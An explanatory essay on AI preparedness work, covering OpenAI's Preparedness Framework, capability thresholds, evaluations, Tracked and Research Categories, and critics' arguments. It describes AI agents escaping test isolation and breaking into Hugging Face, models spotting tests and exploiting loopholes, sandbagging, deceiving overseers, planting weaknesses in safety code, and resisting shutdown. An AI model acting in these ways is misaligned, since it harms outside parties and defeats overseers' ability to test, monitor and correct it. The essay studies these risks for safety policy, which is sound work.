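# Why advanced AI is thought to need dedicated preparedness work, and which risks that work covers

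## What is preparedness work, and how did it begin?

Preparedness work is the effort to forecast, measure and guard against catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models before those models cause harm. Most of it happens at the companies that build the models. The name comes from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which announced a Preparedness team in October 2023 and published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. AI companies also do a lot of product safety, the everyday work of reducing harm from released products, in which staff learn largely from observed use and incidents.

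### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

Such a model can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately causes harm with a model's help, as when a terrorist consults a chatbot to fix a problem in making a biological weapon. Misalignment is when a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a case from the company's own cybersecurity tests in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

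A threat model describes, step by step, how a capability could lead to a particular severe harm and who would cause it. For example, a person with basic training in biology might use an AI model to troubleshoot laboratory work they could not otherwise complete, produce a known pathogen, and release it.

Whether that story is worth worrying about depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In an update for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI (2023) reported that outside testers had put the same weapons-related questions to GPT-4, before its release, and to ordinary search engines. Research with the model was faster, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI still judged that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to give someone a weapon.

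A capability evaluation is a test designed to bring out the full extent of what a model can do. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran one on early versions of GPT-4 to see whether they could copy themselves and gather resources on their own, and found them ineffective at it.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical opens a route that has no precedent. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

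A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as training a model to refuse weapons questions or checking who customers are before giving them access.

### Where the work came from

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the US government, as ANSI (2023), the American standards body, reported. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists these commitments, starting with testing and going on to measures such as watermarks on synthetic images and research on bias. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm probe each major new model for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They agreed to look closely at weapons development, cyberattacks, models controlling physical systems and models copying themselves, as well as societal risks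 such as discrimination. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's controls.

Where these promises concerned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The companies did not set a level of ability in any of the eight commitments at which they would hold a model back.

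OpenAI announced its Preparedness team three months later, shortly before the British summit, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry. In the announcement, OpenAI asked how dangerous frontier systems are when people misuse them, both now and in the future. It also asked how a company could build a sound framework for monitoring, evaluating, predicting and protecting against these systems' dangerous capabilities, and what malicious actors might do with stolen model weights.

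The team began with four categories of risk:

- individualized persuasion, which is persuasion tailored to the person on the receiving end;
- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, usually shortened to CBRN;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and adjust to obstacles without human help.

The last of these differs a little from the rest, because a model could copy itself across the internet without a malicious user. OpenAI already had a Safety Systems team, which worked on deploying its current best models safely, and a Superalignment team, which worked on keeping systems much smarter than people in line with human intent. In the summit update, OpenAI introduced Preparedness as the team for risks from misuse, but the team's remit included some misalignment from the start.

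Before it formed the team, OpenAI already ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had reviewed GPT-4. That board decided only whether to deploy a model, not whether to train one. The new framework was meant to cover development too. OpenAI said it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", which others in the field were using for similar documents, because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for instance through a better algorithm. The company wanted rules that would apply however the jump came about.

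Mądry set out the purpose of preparedness work most plainly in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023), submitted to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. He explained that OpenAI had learned much of what it knew about safety by releasing successively stronger systems and watching what went wrong. He wanted the same respect for evidence in work on catastrophic risk, and the stated aim was to move the discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions". Prediction matters because some protections take a long time to build, and a company that waits until a model turns out to be dangerous will start on them late. He also described a separate stream of work on "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had yet thought to track. As part of it, OpenAI ran a public contest for overlooked forms of catastrophic misuse, with $25,000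 in credits for each of the ten best entries. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country and disrupting flight paths by radio.

The first framework appeared on 18 December 2023 in a version marked "beta". In it, OpenAI (2023) called its own estimates of the risk levels speculative and left the details of the evaluations for later. The work that began in 2023 was therefore closer to a programme for building measurements than to a set of measurements that already worked.

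### From threat model to release decision

The 2025 framework gives the fullest public account of how the process should run. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to major new agent systems, including those only its own staff will use. It also applies when the company changes how people can use an existing model, for example by publishing its weights.

The process starts with a threat model for each of three areas that OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An area must meet five criteria to qualify, including that the harm is severe and that evaluators can measure the capability behind it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff from across the company, reviews and approves the threat models.

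OpenAI derives thresholds from each threat model. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help as uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

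OpenAI then puts every covered model through what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of skills that stand in for the dangerous ability itself. Each test has a score fixed beforehand as a warning sign. To find out what a determined adversary could extract, the testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, rather than the one customers will get, and run it at maximum settings with the best available supporting software. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better way of drawing the ability out. If the automated scores are inconclusive, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve red-teaming by experts, a study in a real laboratory or an evaluation by an outside organisation.

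Staff write up the test results in a Capabilities Report, which the group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not, or needs further study. The scores alone don't settle this decision, which OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". The group can therefore discount a misleading test, but this also leaves room to dispute unwelcome results.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the company must also write a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could still occur, matches each to specific safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. The argument for protection against malicious users may rest on refusals that withstand attempts to trick the model, monitoring that catches abusers in time, or limiting access to people the company trusts. For a misaligned model, the argument may rest on showing that the model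 cannot carry out the harm alone, or that human and automated overseers would stop it. A model at High must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model at Critical must also have them during development, and under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what a sufficient standard would be.

The Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them or changing the terms of release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, may accept any remaining risk, and can act without the group. The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. In this process, only OpenAI's board of directors can overrule the chief executive, by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. The board's Safety and Security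 Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

In the 2023 version, the Preparedness team had its own role, which was to run the evaluations and send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The 2025 list of roles does not include the team separately, and its current status is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a newspaper report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which the company denies.

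The 2025 process was still in force in 2026. That May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. For deployment decisions, the framework referred readers to the 2025 text, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The 2025 process puts most of its checks just before release, but since May 2026 the emphasis has moved to earlier stages of a model's life. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it would revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method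 in which a model learns from rewards.

### One release, two kinds of safety work

Suppose a company is about to release a model noticeably better than its predecessor at reading laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed.

The product-safety staff test the model roughly as customers will use it. They ask it for abusive content or dangerous instructions and check whether it refuses or offers something harmless instead. This is the traditional form of pre-release check that Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The staff also try to lead the model astray over a long conversation. They fix the problems they find, but much of their best information arrives after the model is released. Chemistry students might complain that it refuses to help with their homework, or swindlers might use it to write convincing letters.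 The staff then investigate, adjust the rules and improve the filters. OpenAI described this loop in 2023 and explained that it is needed because nobody can foresee in a laboratory all the ways in which people will use or abuse a system.

The preparedness staff test a different copy of the same model, one that seldom refuses. They ask whether it could help a novice get further towards making a known pathogen than the tools of 2021 could. If the automated tests come out above the warning score, and the biologists called in for a deeper study cannot agree on what that means, the company might still treat the model as High. OpenAI has done this with real models when it could not rule out that they had reached a threshold. The model's release would then wait for a Safeguards Report. Staff would add monitoring for suspicious biology requests, limit the fullest laboratory help to vetted institutions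 and tighten security around the weights.

Product-safety and preparedness staff share many tools. The Safeguards Report also covers the refusals that product-safety staff trained into the model, but these have to meet a harder test. The model must do more than refuse a plainly worded request, because the people in the threat model will keep trying, and the report has to show how much skill and time they would need to get through. Preparedness staff must also reach their conclusion before any customer has used the model. An ordinary user of the finished product might notice only an occasional refusal to answer a question about microbes.

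### The same work elsewhere

Other organisations were doing similar work. By December 2023 OpenAI was crediting others for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, the name that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses for its own framework. OpenAI later modelled its pair of reports partly on Anthropic's. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests its Gemini models with automated evaluations and specialist red teams. Kumari notes that its documentation reports content safety and advanced capabilities separately, which is close to the division between product safety and preparedness. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' models from outside and does not seek to impose requirements on them. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) counted three years of such experience, which means this work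 also began in 2023.

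## Why might ordinary product safety miss the worst risks?

Ordinary product safety means releasing a model, watching what goes wrong and fixing it, which works reasonably well for most harms. The argument that it fails for the worst harms has five premises. Training can give a model dangerous abilities that nobody intended. Some harms are too large or permanent to learn from after the event. A clean record is weak evidence that rare events won't happen. The danger can begin before release, when the company has no customers to learn from. Finally, safeguards can take longer to build than dangerous capabilities take to arrive.

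Two papers set out most of this argument in 2023, some months before OpenAI announced its Preparedness team. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) argued that developers should test general-purpose models for abilities that could cause harm on an extreme scale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) used similar reasoning to argue for government regulation of frontier models. Both papers had co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the argument came partly from people working at the companies it concerned.

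Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made one of the fullest cases against the argument for dedicated preparedness work, objecting to nearly every premise. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a technology that society can absorb much as it absorbed earlier ones. They want governments to concentrate on withstanding shocks because they doubt that anyone can predict them well.

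### Abilities that nobody aimed for

A frontier model usually starts by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text and code. This training gives it skills as different as translation and programming, without developers building in each one separately. Shevlane and colleagues point out that developers have only imperfect methods for steering this process. They could end up with a model that is good at deception, hacking or weapons design without trying to.

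Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a model's overall performance, measured as its error rate on the training task, from its particular abilities. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve quite suddenly.

People discover some of a model's abilities only after its release. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when asked to reason step by step. Customers also retrain models on their own data and connect them to search engines and other software. A model can therefore become more capable after its pre-release tests, even if the developer doesn't change it.

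The developer also usually cannot remove the dangerous abilities and keep the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages to steal passwords. The criminal might use a model to read a target's social media profiles and write a friendly email. Neither task is malicious in itself. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or a thief, and the model cannot distinguish the two.

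A common objection is that the sudden jumps are partly a result of how researchers measure performance. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to about 60%. Researchers who score only finished tasks would therefore see a sudden jump, even though the model improved only modestly on each step.

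This objection weakens the claim that nobody can foresee new abilities, but it is not as good a reason to relax. A person attempting a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure also has to get the whole sequence of steps right, so the model's usefulness to that person could rise almost as abruptly as its score, although being able to retry failed steps would make the rise less abrupt. If the underlying skill grows steadily, evaluators may be able to foresee the danger, provided they measure performance on each step.

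### Harms too large to learn from

Shevlane and colleagues define extreme risks by their scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on the order of a war between states. A company that waited for one of these before acting would learn from it, but only after unacceptable harm. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that past releases provide important information, but that a new kind of severe harm may require significant safeguards before it has ever happened.

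A carmaker can recall a car with faulty brakes, but a developer cannot recall a model once strangers have copies of its weights, which makes the risks worse. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could apply to access. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Meta could not have withdrawn those copies if it had later discovered a dangerous ability in LLaMA.

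This premise rests on a general principle of risk management. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from fellow philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Price thinks we should treat catastrophic AI risk as emergency rooms treat suspected heart attacks, accepting false alarms to avoid missing a real danger.

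One objection is that dangerous industries have become safer without anyone foreseeing every accident. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the costs, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. But each accident was small compared with the society around it, and the survivors could write new rules. These examples therefore support learning from disasters only where a society can recover from the first few.

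Another objection is called Pascal's mugging. If a large enough harm deserves attention however unlikely it is, then anyone who can imagine a terrible enough outcome can demand unlimited precautions against it. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are far from tiny. His answer depends on those probabilities being sound, and critics dispute them too.

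### A clean record is weak evidence about rare events

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people. On average, such attacks would kill 200 people a year. Yet if the yearly chance stays constant, the chance of five years in a row without such an attack is about 90% (0.98⁵).

A faulty product might also kill 200 people a year, but one at a time. The first death would come, on average, within two days of release, and after a month or two the company would have dozens of cases to investigate. The average toll is the same, but the product-safety loop would catch this second problem quickly, while the company would probably see no sign of the first problem for years.

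| Yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 | Average deaths a year | Chance of five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 99.5% |
| 2% | 200 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 59% |
| 45% | 4,500 | 5% |

Five years without a catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence that the risk is low. At the usual 95% confidence level, an observer can reject a given yearly chance of catastrophe only if it would have made five such years less than 5% likely, which rules out only chances above about 45%. Ruling out a yearly chance of 2% would take about 150 years without a catastrophe.

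The same point holds for somebody who starts with an opinion. If a manager initially thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or zero, five quiet years should lower the probability they give to the 2% view only from 50% to about 47%.

Assuming a constant chance also makes the clean record look more reassuring than it is, because models change. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models had so far been safe to release in the tracked areas because of the models' own limitations. A clean record from models that couldn't do much harm is poor evidence about later models that can.

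None of this shows that the true chance is near 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from many similar crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by a factor of ten or more. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put a 5% probability on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as human extinction. That figure is often quoted, but the survey measured the researchers' beliefs without showing how often such beliefs turn out right.

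Price replies that AI differs from more familiar risks only in degree. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100 launches. NASA had to decide whether to launch even though nobody had run large statistical trials. A record of 20 safe launches would hardly have shown who was right, because it had about an 82% chance of occurring even on the engineers' estimate.

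Price is right that decisions can't wait for good probabilities, but this doesn't make the available ones good. By the calculation above, a record without a catastrophe can neither refute nor support an estimate of 2%. Evidence has to come from somewhere else, and another example from Narayanan and Kapoor suggests direct observation. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty was in their measurements, and further observation removed it. People can also test whether a model can guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure. Such a capability evaluation doesn't give the probability of an attack, but it can show whether one of the attack's necessary steps is feasible.

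Critics could also answer that disasters seldom come without warning, so a company can learn from near misses. It can, but only if someone is looking for them and managers listen. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had identified the fault in the rocket's rubber seals, and one of them had predicted a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier. The evening before the launch, NASA officials objected to a delay, and the engineers' own managers then overruled them.

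### Danger before release

In 2023, a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to build and far less to run. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that many more people could afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one. A thief who copies the model's weights avoids the cost of building it, and can do so before the developer has released anything. Serious security work that starts only at launch may therefore be too late to prevent a theft.

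A company's own use of a model can also be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to plan for threats from insiders, outsiders and the model itself. AI companies use new models as coding assistants for their researchers, and a misaligned assistant with enough skill could insert subtle weaknesses into the code. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that internal use, too, could require testing beforehand. OpenAI later adopted a version of this idea in its 2025 framework, which requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI worries that such a model, if it could also act on its own for long stretches, might get around the software that isolates and monitors it, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

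One objection is that an unreleased model has little contact with the outside world. Shevlane and colleagues themselves say that release greatly increases a model's exposure to the world. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let a similar machine run a factory.

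This is reassuring only if a system behaves the same way on important tasks as on minor ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by models as an engineering problem, and they note that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect a model's internals. They may be right, but someone still has to do that engineering before the model gets access to anything important. A model can also harm an outside organisation without being released, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during OpenAI's own testing.

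Theft of a model's weights is weaker support for the premise than it seems, at least where the thief gains only a head start. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. If so, guarding the weights would delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it, and the delay would be useful mainly if defenders used it to repair their systems.

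### Safeguards that arrive late

Suppose a company needs twelve months to build reliable monitoring for biology requests, and a model that needs this monitoring will be finished in six. If the company starts now, the model will be ready six months before the monitoring. If it waits for tests to confirm the danger once the model is finished, the gap will be a year. Until the monitoring is ready, the company must either hold the model back or release it without enough protection.

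OpenAI applied this reasoning to AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches the Critical threshold. Because this work is slow, OpenAI's framework calls for significant progress on it by the time a model reaches High, the lower threshold.

Evidence about how fast capabilities are improving is easier to find than evidence about how fast safeguards are. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year to February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour. They also report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. A company in that position needs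 safeguards that already exist. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, called the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. That is his judgement, though, and the coding figures measure only capabilities.

A company can respond to the timing problem by delaying release. Shevlane and colleagues recommend making no firm promises to customers or investors about release dates, so that the company remains free to wait. But waiting protects the public only until another developer builds a similarly capable model. An early example is Google DeepMind's Gopher, which did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests and existed about seven months after GPT-3 was announced.

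The idea of slow diffusion poses a larger challenge. On the normal-technology view, an invention changes the economy only after companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and satisfied regulators, which takes time. If AI's dangers spread at the same speed, society would have years to respond. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a forecasting group, disputes both that diffusion is slow and that strict speed limits hold back AI progress. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have overtaken some of the essay's predictions, or soon will.

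Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, however, largely accept that slow diffusion doesn't protect against deliberate misuse. Their May 2026 essay relies on slow diffusion in its argument about jobs but not in its argument about misuse. They write that an attacker need not go through the slow process of organisational adoption to do harm. A criminal can therefore use a new model on the day it appears.

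Their argument about misuse relies on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect models' trained refusals to remain easy to get around, because the same request can be innocent or malicious. So they would put the main defences at later stages of an attack. Email filters can catch phishing, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, whether or not the sender or customer used AI.

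The authors' best precedent comes from cybersecurity. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have long outperformed people, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them and had the advantage of deeper access to the systems they were testing. The authors admit that similar transitions were rough. When self-spreading malicious programs first appeared, attackers were ahead for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

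Resilience and preparedness overlap more than the dispute suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience to include action before harm occurs, and they recommend early-warning systems. They also think well-run pre-release evaluations could give defenders more time. Governments need to know what the next models can do before they can decide which hospitals, power grids or laboratories to strengthen first. The two sides still disagree about how much to rely on controls at the AI company. The critics have a strong point here, because if an equally capable open model appears a few months later, a company's controls on its own model will only have delayed the danger.

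### Acting on incomplete evidence

Together, the premises put policymakers in what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Both mistakes are real. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, on the grounds that criminals would use encryption to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these measures back, and that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have made ordinary people less secure. Price's emergency room has a similar weakness as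 a model for AI. A false alarm about a heart attack leads to some tests and a night in hospital, while one about an AI model may cut off biologists or security researchers who need it, and may leave a powerful technology in fewer hands.

If the tests are good, preparedness work reduces the expense of false alarms by making the expensive measures conditional. A company funds threat models, evaluations and early work on safeguards now, but restricts the model only if a result crosses a capability threshold.

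The tests will often be inconclusive, so the company also has to decide whether to act only when a danger is proven or whenever it can't be ruled out. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out a danger, without having shown that it existed. This approach is reasonable where the possible harm is mass death and the safeguard is a filter on a narrow set of biology questions. It would be much harder to defend for withholding a whole model from everyone, because people would lose much more if the danger turned out not to exist.

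### The charge of distraction

Other critics are less concerned with whether catastrophic risks are real. They object that talk about these risks draws attention away from people already harmed by biased software, fake pornography or misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It also suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

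Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

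Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause. In the later studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

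The doomsday headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The corresponding rating for immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and showed no reliable change in the third, whereas it should have fallen if the distraction charge were right. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

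One result in the second study did suggest distraction. People who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. The larger third study found no such fall. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on impact mixed and conclude that they found no consistent sign of distraction. Hoes also qualified her claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

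These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public stop caring about bias or misinformation. They don't test whether preparedness work takes money and staff from product safety, which is the concern that matters most for an AI company. A specialist who spends a year on weapons evaluations can't spend that year on fraud or harassment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as inequality, job losses and the erosion of trust matter far more than the catastrophic ones. Price answers that sensible governance has to deal with both kinds of risk and that studying them together wastes less effort, though he admits that budgets force choices. A company can fairly claim that its preparedness work doesn't compete with product safety only if it funds both.

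### What the argument supports

The case for doing more than product safety depends most on one of the five premises, that some plausible harms are too large or too permanent to learn from. If every harm were small enough to repair, a company could tolerate unexpected abilities and an uninformative safety record. Someone who accepts this premise, and that a few years without serious harm prove little, has good reason to want capability evaluations before release. If stolen weights and internal use are also dangerous, testing and security have to begin during development. If safeguards are slow to build, work on them has to begin before any test finds a dangerous capability.

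This argument supports doing certain work in advance, but it does not establish who should do it. Product-safety staff could take it on, given enough time and the right expertise, and outside bodies could do some of the testing. Supporters of a separate team also have to show that companies do this work badly when they leave it to people with other duties.

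## What makes a risk a preparedness category?

No company can write threat models, build tests and prepare safeguards for every harm that someone can imagine, so it has to choose. In April 2025 OpenAI published the five criteria it uses, which it based partly on a framework from Meta, the owner of Facebook. A capability area becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all of them:

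- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators can build or borrow tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using tools such as those available in 2021.
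- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible measure can stop it from following.

The clearest fit is a novice using a model to help make a known pathogen. Biologists can lay out the steps, and evaluators can test how much a model helps with each one. The resulting outbreak could kill thousands of people. Few novices could have caused one with the tools of 2021, and the release can't be undone once the virus is spreading.

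The 2021 date fixes the baseline for comparison. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the last, a company that compared each model only with its predecessor would see only small changes and might never act. Measured against 2021, the fifth such model would raise that chance by ten points.

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguard requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

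Applying the criteria takes judgement. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because it could rapidly accelerate capabilities in a way that is hard to follow, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI does not track nuclear weapons, although a threat model for a nuclear bomb is much clearer about who would die and how.

### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI's Tracked Categories come with regular tests and required safeguards, but for Research Categories it promises only to develop threat models, improve measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group periodically receives the results and considers whether to recommend changing the rules.

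The 2025 framework has five Research Categories:

- long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, gathering resources and resisting shutdown;
- sandbagging, which means behaving so differently in safety tests that the results no longer reflect real use;
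- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

Sandbagging might never kill anyone directly, but a model that hid its skill in biology could pass the biology safety tests. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a test that overcomes the problem, or else by using a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability.

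The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has named and can measure. Scoring a model on virology questions is far easier than finding out how it behaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched, so a company that insists on measurement may end up tracking the risks that are easiest to test.

OpenAI has a good reason to ask for measurements before setting thresholds. It can reply that a threshold is useless without a measurement to show when a model has crossed it, and that staff would otherwise have to argue every release from scratch. But immature tests don't justify leaving a severe risk without binding protection. OpenAI's plan for sandbagging is already to assume the worst within reason until better tests exist, and the company could do the same for other dangers that fail only the "measurable"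 criterion.

OpenAI named long-range autonomy as a danger but did not track it or set fixed thresholds for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI's promise to publish test results mentions only Tracked Categories. The reviewer also found it unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure the others. If a model with long-range autonomy also reached High in a Tracked Category, OpenAI listed a report on safeguards against misalignment as a "potential response". The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 came close to what the company had described fifteen months earlier. Tracking long-range autonomy might not have prevented the break-in, but it would have required OpenAI to test for it regularly.

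### Nuclear weapons, chatbots and jobs

OpenAI tracked nuclear risks in 2023 and moved them to a research category in 2025. These risks easily meet the severity criterion, and nobody can undo a nuclear explosion. They would also be net new if AI allowed a small group to build a bomb, since no such group has built one with existing tools.

Plausibility is less certain. OpenAI acknowledges that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but argues that building a working weapon requires much secret expertise. It also requires fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply, and specialised equipment.

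Nuclear weapons development most clearly fails the measurability criterion. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting because so much of the information is classified. An evaluator without access to that information might not know whether a model's answer was right. OpenAI still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with weapons, tests how well the models refuse, and plans to consult US national security officials.

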